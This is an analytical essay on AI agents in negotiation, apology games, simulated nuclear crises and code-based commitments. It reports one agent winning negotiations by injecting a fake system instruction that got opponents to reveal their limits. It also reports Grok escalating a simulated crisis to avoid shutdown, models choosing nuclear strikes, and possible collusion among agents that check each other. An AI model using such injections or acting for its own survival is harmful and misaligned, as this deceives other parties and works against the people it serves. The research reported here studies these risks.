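Unlike players in the prisoner's dilemma, negotiators can leave, and tone may affect whether they do. Vaccaro, Caosun and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Advancing AI Negotiations* through a competition run from MIT, and later published the results in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. Contestants from more than 40 countries wrote instructions for agents, which took part in 180,098 negotiations. All the agents ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024.

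In a preliminary round, the agents haggled over a used table. In the final, each of 197 agents met every other agent in both roles, bargaining over the price of a chair, a rental contract and a job contract. Agents that failed to agree on a price for the chair got nothing. The contracts covered several issues, and agents that reached no deal got 500 points out of a possible 3,500.

Another model, GPT-4.5, scored each set of instructions from 0 to 100 for warmth and for dominance. Warmth meant being friendly and showing sympathy for the other side's needs. Dominance meant being firm and pushing one's own interests. The same instructions could score high on both. One of the researchers also scored a fifth of the instructions by hand, and those scores agreed well with GPT-4.5's. The scores measure what the contestants asked for, not how each conversation sounded, but agents with warmer instructions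 did express more gratitude, use more positive language and ask more questions.

Warmer agents reached more deals in all four scenarios, though often on slightly worse terms for themselves. In the rental negotiation, agents with 50 more points of warmth scored about 90 points lower per completed deal, but about 226 points higher across all negotiations, including those that failed.

The reason is that agents scored so much less when they failed to reach a deal. They averaged about 1,900 points in the rental negotiation and reached a deal 63% of the time, so a deal must have been worth roughly 2,700 points, compared with 500 for no deal. Giving up 90 points per deal therefore raises an agent's average score if it makes a deal about three percentage points more likely.

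Dominance helped agents get better terms in some scenarios. Agents with 50 more points of dominance earned about $4 more per completed deal over the chair, where the average gain was around $40, and scored 28 more points in the job negotiation. Dominance had no reliable effect on earnings from completed deals over the table or the rental contract.

It is less certain that dominance also makes negotiations fail. Walsh, in *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations*, reports that aggressive agents were more likely to end in deadlock, and Vaccaro and colleagues draw a similar conclusion from indirect evidence. Dominant agents had longer conversations, and longer conversations were more likely to fail, but Vaccaro and colleagues' regressions showed no reliable direct link between dominance and failure to reach a deal in any scenario.

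Coldness seems to be a bigger problem than firmness. MIT Sloan's *Even AI won't tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026) contrasts two agents. "The Art of the Deal" had instructions to use ruthless tactics and care only about winning. Other agents routinely walked away from it, so it captured little value. "Therapist 2.0" had instructions to build rapport above all, but also to use what it learned about its opponent to get "every drop of value" from the deal. It was good at both reaching deals and getting value from them.

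Therapist 2.0's warmth was a tactic, since its instructions made the purpose of the rapport clear. Among people, faked emotion can damage later trust. The agents in this competition had no memory of earlier encounters, so the results can't show whether opponents would learn to distrust such warmth. The competition also didn't measure anger, but its results are consistent with *Deal Me Maybe*, in which angry buyers failed to close deals.

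An agent that walks away from a ruthless opponent resembles a person who rejects an insulting offer in the ultimatum game. Walking away would be costly punishment if the agent gave up a deal that was better than its alternative, but sensible if the opponent never made an acceptable offer. The reported results don't distinguish between these cases. Jared Curhan, one of the researchers, told Walsh that warmth may matter less when one side has very poor alternatives, because that side may stay and put up with the coldness.

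The link between warmth and success may not be entirely causal. The researchers didn't assign warmth at random, so contestants who wrote warm instructions may also have written better ones in other ways. The link was also weak, with warmth and dominance together explaining about 1% or less of the variation in the money or points that agents earned. And all the agents ran on the same small model, which might respond to politeness more than newer models do. Still, contestants could have learned from the results, since they made their agents colder and more dominant on average after getting feedback on the preliminary round.

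One successful agent, "Inject+Voss", didn't need to influence its opponent's feelings. It sent a message that looked like a system instruction, asking the other agent to list its offers from opening to best and final, and promising that the answer would stay hidden. It then used the answer to press for better terms. This made it one of the best agents at claiming value, although its opponents' ratings put it in the bottom 12% for the impression it left. Anger helps a negotiator largely by suggesting that it won't concede any further, so an agent that can be tricked into revealing its limit gains little from acting angry.

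### Apologies and what follows them

A display of regret is useful to the receiver if it predicts better behaviour. In *From Apology to Action*, Ufeoshi, Di Stefano and colleagues (2026) tested whether apologies do so, using four models in a prisoner's dilemma. They told two copies of the same model how a round had ended, for example that one copy had defected while the other cooperated. Each copy then decided whether to send an apology of up to 30 words. After seeing whether the other had apologised, each chose whether to cooperate in the next round.

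GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro apologised almost every time they had defected and rarely when they had cooperated. Claude Opus 4.8 was less consistent. Mistral Large 3 apologised readily even when it was the victim. In one set of 30 trials in which one copy had exploited the other, both copies apologised and then defected every time.

The table shows what happened when a model apologised after exploiting its partner.

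| Model | Apologiser then cooperated | Victim then cooperated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 96% | 66% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99% | 46% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 73% | 76% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 48% | 21% |

Claude's apologies helped predict whether it would cooperate. When it didn't apologise after exploiting its partner, it cooperated only 41% of the time, and its partner cooperated 46% of the time. Mistral was sometimes less likely to cooperate if it had apologised. After both copies had defected, it cooperated 49% of the time if it had apologised and 94% if it hadn't.

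Gemini almost always cooperated after apologizing, yet its victims cooperated less than half the time. They may have predicted that it would defect again. But even a victim that predicted cooperation with certainty would do better in the next round by defecting. Victims may also have been retaliating once before returning to cooperation.

In a second experiment, the exploited copy had a penalty of 10 and the exploiter had none. When the exploiter apologised, it could also compensate the exploited copy by taking on some of that penalty. With Gemini, compensation appears to have made a large difference. In the 8 trials where the exploiter took on some of the penalty, both copies then cooperated every time. In the 22 trials where it only apologised, the exploiter always cooperated, but the exploited copy defected in 18.

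The other models don't show the same pattern. GPT-5.5 paid in 29 of 30 trials, and both copies cooperated after every payment. But exploited copies of GPT-5.5 almost always cooperated anyway, defecting in 2 of 60 trials across the experiment. Claude did worse when it paid, with both copies cooperating in 3 of 14 trials, compared with 9 of 16 when it only apologised. Mistral paid every time, and the victim cooperated once in 30 trials.

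The size of the payment might explain some of this. Gemini paid 5 points on average, which leaves the two sides equal, while Claude paid 3.7 and Mistral 3.5, which leaves the victim still worse off. This is only a guess, because the agents chose whether to pay and how much. An experimenter would have to assign payments at random to measure their effect.

Some of the broken promises were probably mistakes. Defection was labelled "Option A" and cooperation "Option B", and agents sometimes mixed them up. In one trial, Claude apologised, gave up two points and proposed that both sides play Option A from then on so that both would do better. Both then defected. Mistral also recommended Option A while talking about rebuilding trust. An agent that confuses the options may believe it is keeping its promise, but its partner loses as much as if the agent had lied.

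Ufeoshi and colleagues paired each model only with itself, so nobody yet knows how well these apologies would work between different models. The differences in the table suggest they could fail badly. If a GPT-5.5 agent forgave Mistral as readily as it forgives copies of itself, and Mistral behaved as it does with its own copies, Mistral would exploit it again about half the time.

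## Threats and escalation by language models in simulated nuclear crises

The idea that seeming irrational can strengthen a threat came from nuclear strategy, so a nuclear crisis is an obvious place to test it on language models. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) describes an early wargame in which five models acted for invented nations. All five escalated in ways that were hard to predict, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. Their written reasons included deterrence and the advantage of striking first. The same year, Max Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national-security experts in a simulated US–China crisis without nuclear options. According to *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), the models' responses in that study could be more aggressive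 than the experts' and shifted when the scenario changed.

These studies showed that models escalate, but they did not show whether a model can gain by seeming dangerous. The best evidence on that comes from Kenneth Payne's *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), in which GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two rival nuclear powers. Payne's earlier prisoner's dilemma tournaments had found lasting differences between companies' models.

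### How the simulation works

Each model played six games against each rival and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. Payne based the two countries loosely on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Alpha has more nuclear weapons and a cautious leader. Beta has a larger army and a leader whom the instructions describe as unpredictable and dramatic. Each turn has four steps:

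1. Each model assesses the situation, including how far it can believe its opponent.
2. It predicts the opponent's next action.
3. It announces what it intends to do (its signal) and privately chooses what it will really do (its action).
4. The simulation reveals both actions at once. The side with the more escalatory action gains territory in proportion to the gap.

The 30 possible actions run from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and population centres. Payne scored them from −95 to 1,000 but showed the models only descriptions of the actions. The first use of a nuclear weapon scores 450, and a threat to destroy cities scores 850. A side wins outright with a territorial lead of 5 points. Otherwise, the side that is ahead when time runs out wins.

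The simulation also includes accidents. Whenever a model chooses a nuclear-level action, even an announcement that it is considering nuclear weapons, the simulation has a 5–15% chance of replacing it with an action one to three steps higher. Only the side that had the accident learns that it was an accident.

### Gemini plays the madman

Gemini came closest to following the madman theory. It cited unpredictability as a strategy in 29% of its turns, and in one game it wrote, "My reputation for unpredictability is a tool, not just a trait." The table compares the three models, and its wins exclude games a model played against a copy of itself.

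| Model | Turns citing unpredictability as a strategy | Actions that matched signals | Opponents' ratings of "not credible" | Wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 14% | 72% | 8% | 8 of 12 (67%) |
| GPT-5.2 | 0% | 75% | 9% | 6 of 12 (50%) |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 29% | 50% | 21% | 4 of 12 (33%) |

Gemini won least often, but this is weak evidence against unpredictability as a strategy. It tied 3–3 with GPT-5.2 and lost 5–1 to Claude. Two equally good players would finish 5–1 or 6–0 in 22% of six-game matches. Claude, which won most often, also cited unpredictability in one turn out of seven.

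Opponents' reactions are more informative. If Gemini's unpredictability frightened them, they should have backed down more often after it used nuclear weapons than after Claude or GPT-5.2 did. They de-escalated after 1 of the 9 turns in which Gemini used nuclear weapons, compared with 1 of 12 for Claude and 2 of 7 for GPT-5.2. There are too few cases to rank the models, but there is no sign that Gemini's reputation helped it.

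The instructions given to Alpha described Beta's leader as erratic, with a "dangerously high" tolerance for risk, so any model playing Beta started with a reputation for madness. Beta won 8 of the 18 games between different models. The reputation evidently gave Beta no overwhelming advantage, although the comparison is rough because Alpha was always the aggressor and the two sides had different forces.

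The role also explains some of what Gemini wrote. Beta's profile describes the leader's style as "intuitive with bravado", and Gemini used the same phrase about itself when it called its unpredictability intentional. But all three models played both roles, and GPT-5.2 almost never treated unpredictability as a strategy. Gemini seems to have been unusually ready to adopt the style its instructions suggested.

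Claude misled its opponents in a more useful way than Gemini did. At low levels of escalation, Claude's actions matched its signals 84% of the time. At higher levels, it usually went further than it had announced, so an opponent could treat its signal as the least it would do. Gemini fell short of its signals about as often as it exceeded them. Like leaders with a general reputation for madness, it left opponents less sure what it would do next or whether giving way would make any difference.

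### Why threats rarely made anyone back down

Opponents de-escalated after 25% of the 268 nuclear-level actions that Payne could follow up. When nuclear weapons were actually used, opponents de-escalated 18% of the time according to the paper's main text, but 14% (4 of 28 cases) according to its appendix. The models also made 285 explicit threats of the form "if you do this, I will do that", and opponents de-escalated on the next turn after 27% of them.

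Eight of the 30 options involved conceding something, if only symbolically, and no model chose any of them in about 650 decisions. The mildest option they chose was to return their forces to their pre-crisis positions, which they did 45 times.

Payne concludes that nuclear threats rarely deterred, but his figures measure compellence better than deterrence. Suppose Alpha threatens to retaliate if Beta uses nuclear weapons, and Beta continues its conventional attack. The threat may have deterred Beta from using nuclear weapons, yet Payne counts it as a failure because Beta did not de-escalate. Payne also does not report how often models de-escalated without being threatened, so it is unclear whether threats made de-escalation more or less likely.

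The rules of Payne's game gave the models little reason to back down. In Ellsberg's account of blackmail, a victim complies because complying is better than being punished. In Payne's game, a side that complies loses territory and gets no settlement. If a model expects its opponent to use a nuclear weapon (450 on the game's scale) and replies with a major conventional attack (80), it loses territory in proportion to the gap of 370. If it also uses a nuclear weapon, there is no gap. So the more believable a threat is, the more reason a model has to match it. Territory decides who wins, although nuclear combat also wears down both sides' forces.

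Games between copies of the same model fit this explanation, though each model played only one. Two copies of Claude mostly found each other's threats credible, and their game ended in seven turns, after one jumped to threatening cities. Two copies of GPT-5.2 found each other's restraint credible, and they played all 40 turns without going beyond nuclear signalling.

Under the scoring rules, a threat to destroy cities also gained no more territory than a lesser nuclear threat until one side had used a nuclear weapon. Payne finds that models gained credibility by acting rather than by signalling, but his rules partly guaranteed that threats would be worth more after action.

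Payne suggests that the models may also have lacked fear, which he thinks restrained Kennedy and Khrushchev in the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. Jacobs quotes two other researchers in *Simulated war scenarios reveal AI's tendency to push toward nuclear strikes*. Tong Zhao of Princeton thinks that models may not understand stakes as people do, and James Johnson of the University of Aberdeen thinks that AI could strengthen deterrence by making threats seem more credible. Both could be right, because an agent that doesn't mind destruction can make believable threats but is also very hard to deter with threats. If two such agents face each other, neither may back down, like the two crazy drivers in the game of chicken.

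### What a deadline did to GPT-5.2

Nine of the games were open-ended, with no time limit except the general maximum of 40 turns. In these games, GPT-5.2 constantly made threats but seldom acted on them, and its opponents came to ignore them. It lost all four of its open-ended games against other models, even though it sometimes detected that they were exploiting its restraint.

The other 12 games had deadlines of 12 to 20 turns, and GPT-5.2 escalated further in them. The median of its highest action in each game rose from 175 (moving nuclear weapons forward) to 900 (between threatening cities and giving a final warning). It used nuclear weapons in all eight of its games with deadlines, compared with one of six open-ended games, counting both sides of the game against itself. Its record improved to six wins in eight games, while Claude's fell from six wins in six games to two in six.

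In one game, whoever held more territory after turn 15 would get the mining rights. GPT-5.2 was behind on the last turn. It wrote that it had no later turn in which to recover and that the alternative to nuclear use was "certain strategic defeat". It then chose a limited nuclear strike and won.

This was a sound gamble under the rules of the game, because GPT-5.2 was going to lose if it did nothing and the simulation had no result worse than losing. A hockey team that is one goal down in the last minute often replaces its goalkeeper with an extra attacker for the same reason, since losing by two goals is no worse than losing by one.

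Escalating was a sound gamble only because the game left out most of the harm of nuclear war. A real country could lose far more than some territory. Suppose the territory is worth 1, and escalating has a 75% chance of saving it, a 20% chance of failing and a 5% chance of starting a war with losses of 1,000. Escalating would then lose about 50 on average, compared with 1 for giving up the territory.

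The other possibility is that something like Claude's desperation in the programming tasks overcame GPT-5.2's restraint. The model's composed reasoning doesn't rule this out, and nobody measured its internal activity during these games.

A later experiment helps separate the two explanations. Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, asked nine models to advise a country called Alpha in the last round of a contest over a resource. Only Alpha had nuclear weapons, so it could destroy its rival without retaliation. The instructions said that the leadership expected to win and didn't mention civilians or ethics. Touchent varied the language of the instructions and whether Alpha was losing, level or winning. The table shows how often five of the models launched a nuclear attack in 30 English-language runs of each version.

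| Model | Losing | Level | Winning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini Pro 3.1 | 100% | 100% | 53% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 97% | 93% | 40% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 10% | 33% | 7% |

A desperate agent should launch mainly when it is losing. GPT-5.2 launched every time, even when Alpha would have won anyway, so desperation is a poor explanation. In all three versions, a launch guaranteed victory at no risk, so it was the best move under the rules. GPT-5.2 had also defected in the last round of every game it played against a generous partner in de Melo and colleagues' experiment. In all three studies, it did what the rules rewarded when there were no later moves to consider. Calculation therefore explains its behavior better than a lapse does, at least for GPT-5.2. Opus 4.6 is harder to interpret, because losing is a reason both to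 gamble and to feel desperate.

Touchent also found that the language a model reasons in affects how often it launches. When it was losing, Opus 4.6 launched in 90% of runs in English but 43% in Japanese. With an English prompt and Alpha already winning, Sonnet 4.6 launched in 93% of runs when told to reason in English and 37% when told to reason in Japanese. An opponent who had rehearsed with the same model in a different language could badly misjudge how likely it was to launch.

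GPT-5.2's escalation under deadlines was probably not emotion-like irrationality, because it served the model's interest as the game defined it and was triggered mainly by the deadline. It also did not win by deterrence. In one game, Claude was close to total victory with one turn left after the current one, and it took GPT-5.2's restraint for weakness. GPT-5.2 then threatened Claude's cities and won. Its willingness to escalate worked because its opponent did not expect it, whereas a disposition to retaliate protects its holder when others know about it.

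### Was it really the deadline?

No scenario in the 21 games was played both with and without a deadline, so some other feature of the scenarios may have changed GPT-5.2's behaviour. The wording of two of the four deadline scenarios came close to recommending nuclear weapons. In one, the models read that success required "decisive nuclear action", and in the other that "all options must be considered" when the alternative was national annihilation.

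Three findings suggest that the deadline mattered anyway. The mining rights scenario contained no such language, yet GPT-5.2 used nuclear weapons in both of its games there. In earlier rounds that Payne mentions, nothing enforced the deadlines, and GPT-5.2 held back even when told its survival depended on striking first. Jensen and Reynolds' benchmark had no deadlines, and adding sentences about a threat to the country's survival and a possible strategic nuclear strike raised GPT-5.2's rate of nuclear threats or use by only 4.2 percentage points. Running each scenario with and without a deadline would settle the question.

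### Accidents and headlines

Payne's paper gives two conflicting accounts of GPT-5.2's most extreme acts. Several footnotes say that the model chose all-out nuclear war. Elsewhere, the paper says that the model chose a final warning in one game and a campaign of tactical strikes in another, and that accidents turned both into all-out war. The second account is probably correct, because it gives the original choices and the rules allow accidents of that size. If so, Gemini was the only model to choose all-out war deliberately, on turn 4 of a scenario in which the instructions said that the side that struck first would probably survive.

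A critique on the forum LessWrong, *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, objects that accidents in the simulation could only escalate a crisis. They happened 46 times, in 18 of the 21 games, and caused two of the three all-out wars, yet Payne includes their results in his figures for how far each model escalated. This is a serious flaw in the figures for all-out war but matters less for the other figures, because accidents replaced only about 7% of all actions. They also can't explain why GPT-5.2 deliberately escalated so much further under deadlines.

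Press reports added to the confusion. Jacobs writes that the models took actions beyond what their own reasoning recommended in 86% of games, but the simulation had overridden them. The most widely reported figure, that tactical nuclear weapons were used in 95% of games, is accurate but easy to misread because it includes any game in which either side used one even once. According to the critique, no model used nuclear weapons in more than 11% of its actions.

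The models' behavior after accidents bears more directly on the madman theory. The instructions prompted them to consider telling the other side that an escalation was unintended, but none ever did. After one accident, Gemini wrote that it would "leverage this 'madman' perception" to secure its gains. Even GPT-5.2 wrote that an accident had opened a "'madman' window", so its 0% in the table must be rounded. Opponents interpreted accidents as deliberate aggression, which gave them another reason to escalate.

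### Newer games with different rules

Later studies found much less nuclear use when models had no instruction to win. *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (League and Dawson, 2026) describes a wargame about a border dispute between two nuclear-armed countries, Red and Blue. When the models set their own aims, they avoided war, although they carried out some nuclear demonstrations. They also avoided war when Red got new tactical nuclear weapons. The models used nuclear weapons only after League and Dawson gave Red the explicit aim of settling the dispute on its own terms. League and Dawson ran each version only a few times, and they let models describe their moves freely instead of having them choose from Payne's list. They acknowledge that they can't tell which difference from Payne's study mattered.

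In a far larger benchmark by Jensen and Reynolds, eight models, including GPT-5.2, answered multiple-choice questions about what a country should do. Of the 151 basic scenarios, 76 were about escalation. In those, each model chose to use nuclear weapons in at most 2% of answers but threatened to use them in 8% to 22%.

The gap between 2% in this benchmark and 95% in Payne's games is smaller than it looks, because the two sides in Payne's games made about 31 decisions per game, over an average of about 16 turns. If each decision carried an independent 2% chance of nuclear use, nearly half of games of that length would include it at least once. The rest of the gap presumably comes from the scenarios, the rules and the way each side reacts to the other.

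Jensen and colleagues also asked each question five times, with the options in random order. All five answers agreed for only 43% of the escalation questions, and for 24% a model chose a nuclear option at least once but not every time. A model that sometimes threatens nuclear war whatever its opponent does gives the opponent little reason to behave well, so it is more like Schelling's guard dog than the fractional threat it at first resembles.

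A model's choices also depend on which country it advises. Averaged across models, the rate of nuclear threats or use was 31% for North Korea and 10% for the United States. Some of this variation may reflect real policy differences, since the models' reasons referred to commitments such as China's promise not to use nuclear weapons first.

Fitoussi (2026), in *I gave five AIs the nuclear button*, found a similar effect in an informal test of newer models. Claude Sonnet 5.5 had to decide whether to destroy an enemy missile battery, which would kill 1,000 enemy civilians but save 1,000 of its own. It struck in 10 of 12 runs when acting for the United States against China, but never when acting for China against the United States. It justified its decisions with moral principles that changed to suit the decision, and never mentioned nationality. Much of Payne's evidence about the models' strategies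 also comes from their own explanations, so it may be unreliable for the same reason.

Fitoussi also tested how models react to a threat against themselves. In one scenario, an AI had to respond to a minor naval incident, and all five models always de-escalated. Fitoussi then added that parliament would shut the AI down that night if it de-escalated again. Grok escalated in 299 of 300 runs, usually citing its own survival as a reason in its private reasoning, while the others still almost always de-escalated. Escalating was how Grok could avoid being shut down, so its response, though it looks like panic, was in its own interest and against that of the country it served.

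In a different game, Mistral's model launched an all-out strike even against an opponent that had made no threats. The scoring rewarded a strike whatever the other side did, so the strike can be explained without anger or fear.

### Do such simulations mislead?

Panda and Reddie (2026) make the main case against these simulations in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*. They argue that wargames exist to study human judgement under pressure, so games between language models provide evidence about the models and not about how people would behave in a crisis. They aren't surprised that models escalate, because the best-known books on nuclear strategy are about threats and resolve, and far fewer texts explain how to accept a defeat or end a limited nuclear war. Governments also publicly exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons, because their threats depend on being believed,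 and express their doubts in private. Models learn mostly from the public statements.

This explanation is plausible but incomplete. GPT-5.2 was presumably trained on much the same books as Claude and Gemini, yet it held back in Payne's open-ended games when they didn't. League and Dawson's suggestion that the objectives cause escalation is also incomplete, because the three models played under the same rules. Training, objectives and deadlines probably all matter, and no study has yet varied them separately.

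Payne also had no human players, so his results can't show that models are more willing than people to use nuclear weapons in this game. The right comparison would be with officials playing the same scenarios under the same rules. Comparing the models with countries, none of which has used a nuclear weapon since 1945, isn't fair because leaders face real destruction, whereas wargames, as League and Dawson note, encourage people to take more action than they would in reality.

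Payne argues that simulations are useful because models can play thousands of games, including some too expensive to run with people, provided that researchers check where models reason like people and where they don't. RUSI's *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, a commentary from a British defence think tank, offers a small check of this kind. In its AI simulations, nuclear use was most likely when the stakes were critical but did not threaten a country's existence, and its author reached similar conclusions from tabletop exercises. The agreement is encouraging, but the same person drew both conclusions, and the exercises may have relied on the same strategic ideas that the models learned from.

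The same commentary reports that decisive victories were rare in its simulations, but Payne's games nearly always ended in one. Payne's rules award an outright win for a large enough lead in territory, so the frequency of decisive victories in his games is weak evidence about real wars. His simulation is better evidence about AI agents that advise or negotiate for people. An agent told to win by a certain date may drop its usual restraint as the date approaches, and an opponent who has seen only its earlier behaviour will not expect the change.

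## Commitments that need no emotion

Anger and guilt can commit people to a course of action because people can't easily decide not to feel them. A software agent may not need either emotion, because its developer can write the commitment into its code. A purchasing agent with a rule against paying more than $100 will refuse a price of $101 however the seller behaves. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) suggests that AI agents could act as commitment devices, carrying out promises with complex conditions. It also calls the ability to commit "dual-use", since this ability can help agents cooperate but can also create new risks. For example, an agent that can commit to a deal can also commit to carrying out a threat.

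A rule written into an agent's code, like a temper, deters only opponents who know about it. The theory of such commitments starts with the easiest case, in which opponents can read the code.

### Programs that read each other

*Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) studies games in which each player submits a program instead of choosing a move. A computer runs both programs, and each can read the other's code before it acts.

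Suppose two players play a single round of the prisoner's dilemma with de Melo and colleagues' payoffs. Each gets 5 if both cooperate and 3 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 7 and the other player gets 2. Players who choose a move directly will defect. But a player could instead submit a program that cooperates if the other player's program is identical to it and otherwise defects. Later papers call this program CliqueBot. The table shows what a player gets with each of three programs.

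| Player's program | Against "always cooperate" | Against "always defect" | Against CliqueBot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 5 | 2 | 2 |
| Always defect | 7 | 3 | 3 |
| CliqueBot | 7 | 3 | 5 |

If the opponent submits CliqueBot, a player gets 5 by submitting it too and at most 3 with any other program. When both submit it, neither can gain by switching, so this is a program equilibrium. Both submitting "always defect" is also an equilibrium, so the players still need a way to settle on the better equilibrium.

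CliqueBot loses nothing by punishing a cheat, because defecting gives it a higher payoff anyway. Tennenholtz also proved a general theorem that covers punishments that hurt the punisher. Programs can sustain any possible outcome that gives each player at least as much as it could secure if all the others tried to minimize its payoff. They do so by punishing anyone who submits a different program. In the earlier theft example, a victim's program could retaliate at a loss of 6 after any theft. A thief's program that had read it would leave the victim alone, so the victim would be as well protected as if it had a perfectly visible temper.

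The theorem allows unfair outcomes as well as fair ones. In the ultimatum game, a responder's program that rejects anything below $9 out of $10 can be part of an equilibrium, just like one that rejects anything below $5.

CliqueBot is also fragile. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out that if one player writes it in C++ and the other in Python, the two versions will defect against each other. One remedy is a program that defects unless it can prove that its opponent will cooperate. A result in mathematical logic shows that two such programs will cooperate if they can search through long enough proofs, despite the apparent circularity of each needing a proof about the other. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, note that opponents can't exploit such a program,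 because it never cooperates without proof.

*Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) proposed a simpler remedy that resembles tit for tat. With a small probability, such as 5%, the program cooperates outright. Otherwise it simulates how the opponent would act against it and copies that move. When two of these programs meet, each simulation contains another, on average about 20 levels deep, until one simulated program cooperates outright and all the levels above copy it. Against a program that always defects, this one would cooperate 5% of the time. With the payoffs above, the defector would average 3.2, well below the 5 it could get by cooperating.

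Language models can already write programs for games in which players can read each other's code. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) found that the models' programs included both cooperative and deceptive strategies. Reading an opponent's code is therefore of limited use if the code can mislead the reader.

### What an opponent would have to check

In Tennenholtz's games, the computer guarantees that the program each player reads is the one that runs, unchanged. In practice, an opponent would have to check this. *Distributed General-Purpose Agent Networks* (2026) points out that a cryptographic key proves who controls it, but not which code or model is running. In its design, an agent proves at startup that its code matches a registered version, without revealing all of the code, and then keeps a log for auditors.

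*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes a way to check which model produced an answer. The provider commits to the model's weights and to a record of the calculation behind the answer. A verifier then follows a random path through the network from output to input and checks that the recorded values fit the weights. This would help an opponent who had rehearsed with a copy of the model, because the provider could no longer secretly substitute a different one. The opponent would still need to know what the model will do, which this check does not show.

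For a neural network, that is the hardest part. Its rule is spread over its weights, so people can't read it as they would a short program. *Reading, Writing and Repairing Game-Theoretic Policies in Weight Space* (Crayton, 2026) tested whether a language model could read the strategies of tiny networks, each with 1,218 weights, that played repeated games. The model recovered the whole strategy in 62 of 66 attempts, which suggests that reading weights may be feasible. But a language model with 100 billion weights is about 80 million times larger than those networks, and it responds to open-ended text instead of an opponent's last move.

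Crayton's repair task is closer to the problem of trust. The model received a network with a fault in one output and had to find where the network's play first went wrong. It succeeded in 5 of 18 attempts and repaired the network in 4, even though it was told that there was a fault. An opponent would face a similar problem with an agent that keeps every promise except in one rare situation, but wouldn't know whether there was anything to find.

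Even partial knowledge of each other may help programs cooperate. In Duclaux and colleagues' experiments, programs with incomplete information about each other cooperated more in the prisoner's dilemma when they were given more information. The researchers warn that AI agents that are supposed to check each other's work could also cooperate to deceive the people relying on them.

Developers can avoid much of the difficulty by keeping the commitment outside the model. In *Get It Cooperating*, Yan, Jiang and colleagues (2024) let GPT-4 agents propose contracts that fined defectors, and ordinary software collected the fines. The agents' total earnings in a prisoner's dilemma rose from 20 to 60. In a more complex game about harvesting apples, they rose by only 33%, and giving the agents more freedom in drafting contracts made their results worse. With such a contract, a player needs to understand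 only a short set of rules and whoever enforces them, not the other agent's network.

### Automated nuclear threats

The most extreme version of a simple rule outside anyone's control is a machine that launches nuclear weapons. The film *Dr. Strangelove* features such a machine. The Soviet Union built a similar system, Dead Hand, but left the final decision to a person. The system monitored for nuclear explosions on Soviet territory. If it detected one and had lost contact with the leadership, it passed the authority to launch to an officer in a bunker.

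Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019), in *A Stable Nuclear Future?*, argue that automation could make nuclear operations more reliable and give leaders more time in a crisis, but that autonomous systems for delivering nuclear weapons could cause accidents and miscalculation. Joshua Schwartz and Michael Horowitz later examined a different use, in which an aggressor automates its threat to make it more believable, since a leader may hesitate to start a nuclear war but a computer would carry out the threat unless programmed otherwise.

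*Delegating Destruction* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) tested this with a scenario set in 2030. Russia has invaded Estonia and threatens to use nuclear weapons if NATO responds with missiles or strike aircraft. In one version, Vladimir Putin would decide whether to launch. In the other, an AI system would launch automatically. The study included three experiments in the United Kingdom, two with members of the public (800 and about 1,060 people) and one with 117 Members of Parliament. Each member of the public read one version, while the MPs read both.

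In the first experiment, people's estimate of the chance that Russia would carry out its threat was 12.3 percentage points higher when the threat was automated. The share who strongly opposed crossing Putin's red line rose from 10.9% to 20%. The second experiment removed a sentence stressing that a computer would make the final decision. People still found the automated threat more believable, but automation no longer had a statistically significant effect on their willingness to back down.

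Among MPs, support for crossing the line was about nine points lower when the threat was automated, even though they put the chance of nuclear use at about 39% in both versions. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that MPs may have felt less sure of their estimate for the automated threat, or may have thought that backing down would be easier to explain to voters because the threat was unprecedented.

Automation also made the threat less precise. In the first experiment, it raised by more than 13 points the perceived chance that Russia would use nuclear weapons by mistake even if NATO stayed behind the line. If these estimates are taken at face value, automation added about as much risk to holding back as to crossing the line. By Schelling's reasoning about the guard dog, that gives a calm opponent no extra reason to hold back, though a frightened one may do so anyway. MPs didn't think accidents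 were significantly more likely with automation.

Accidents are a serious concern because an automated threat is believable only when nobody can call it off. In September 1983, a Soviet warning system wrongly reported an American nuclear attack. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm and didn't pass it on, but a machine that acted on the warning alone would have launched a counterattack.

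The experiments also left out the problem of proving that the system was on, because participants read that British and American intelligence had confirmed it. In *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (2026), Schwartz and Horowitz call the effects they found "meaningful but modest" and acknowledge that a real government would struggle to prove that its system was on. It wouldn't share the source code, in case an enemy found a weakness, and it would have a reason to bluff. In principle, a trusted AI inspector could read the code, report whether it does what the government claims, and then have its memory erased. Both governments would first have to agree on an inspector, and the code could still change afterwards.

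Some governments have ruled such systems out. According to AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might*, a US law for the 2025 fiscal year calls for a human role in nuclear decisions, and Joe Biden and Xi Jinping reached a similar understanding in late 2024.

### When both sides commit first

Two drivers who can commit with perfect credibility can still crash in the game of chicken. Their credibility may even make a crash more likely, because the first driver to throw out the steering wheel wins, so both have a reason to hurry. *The "Commitment Races" problem* (Kokotajlo, 2019) argues that advanced AI systems could be drawn into similar races to commit first. The argument concerns agents that care only about the consequences of their choices, and not about how a situation arose. Such agents will threaten anyone who might give in, and will give in to threats they believe.

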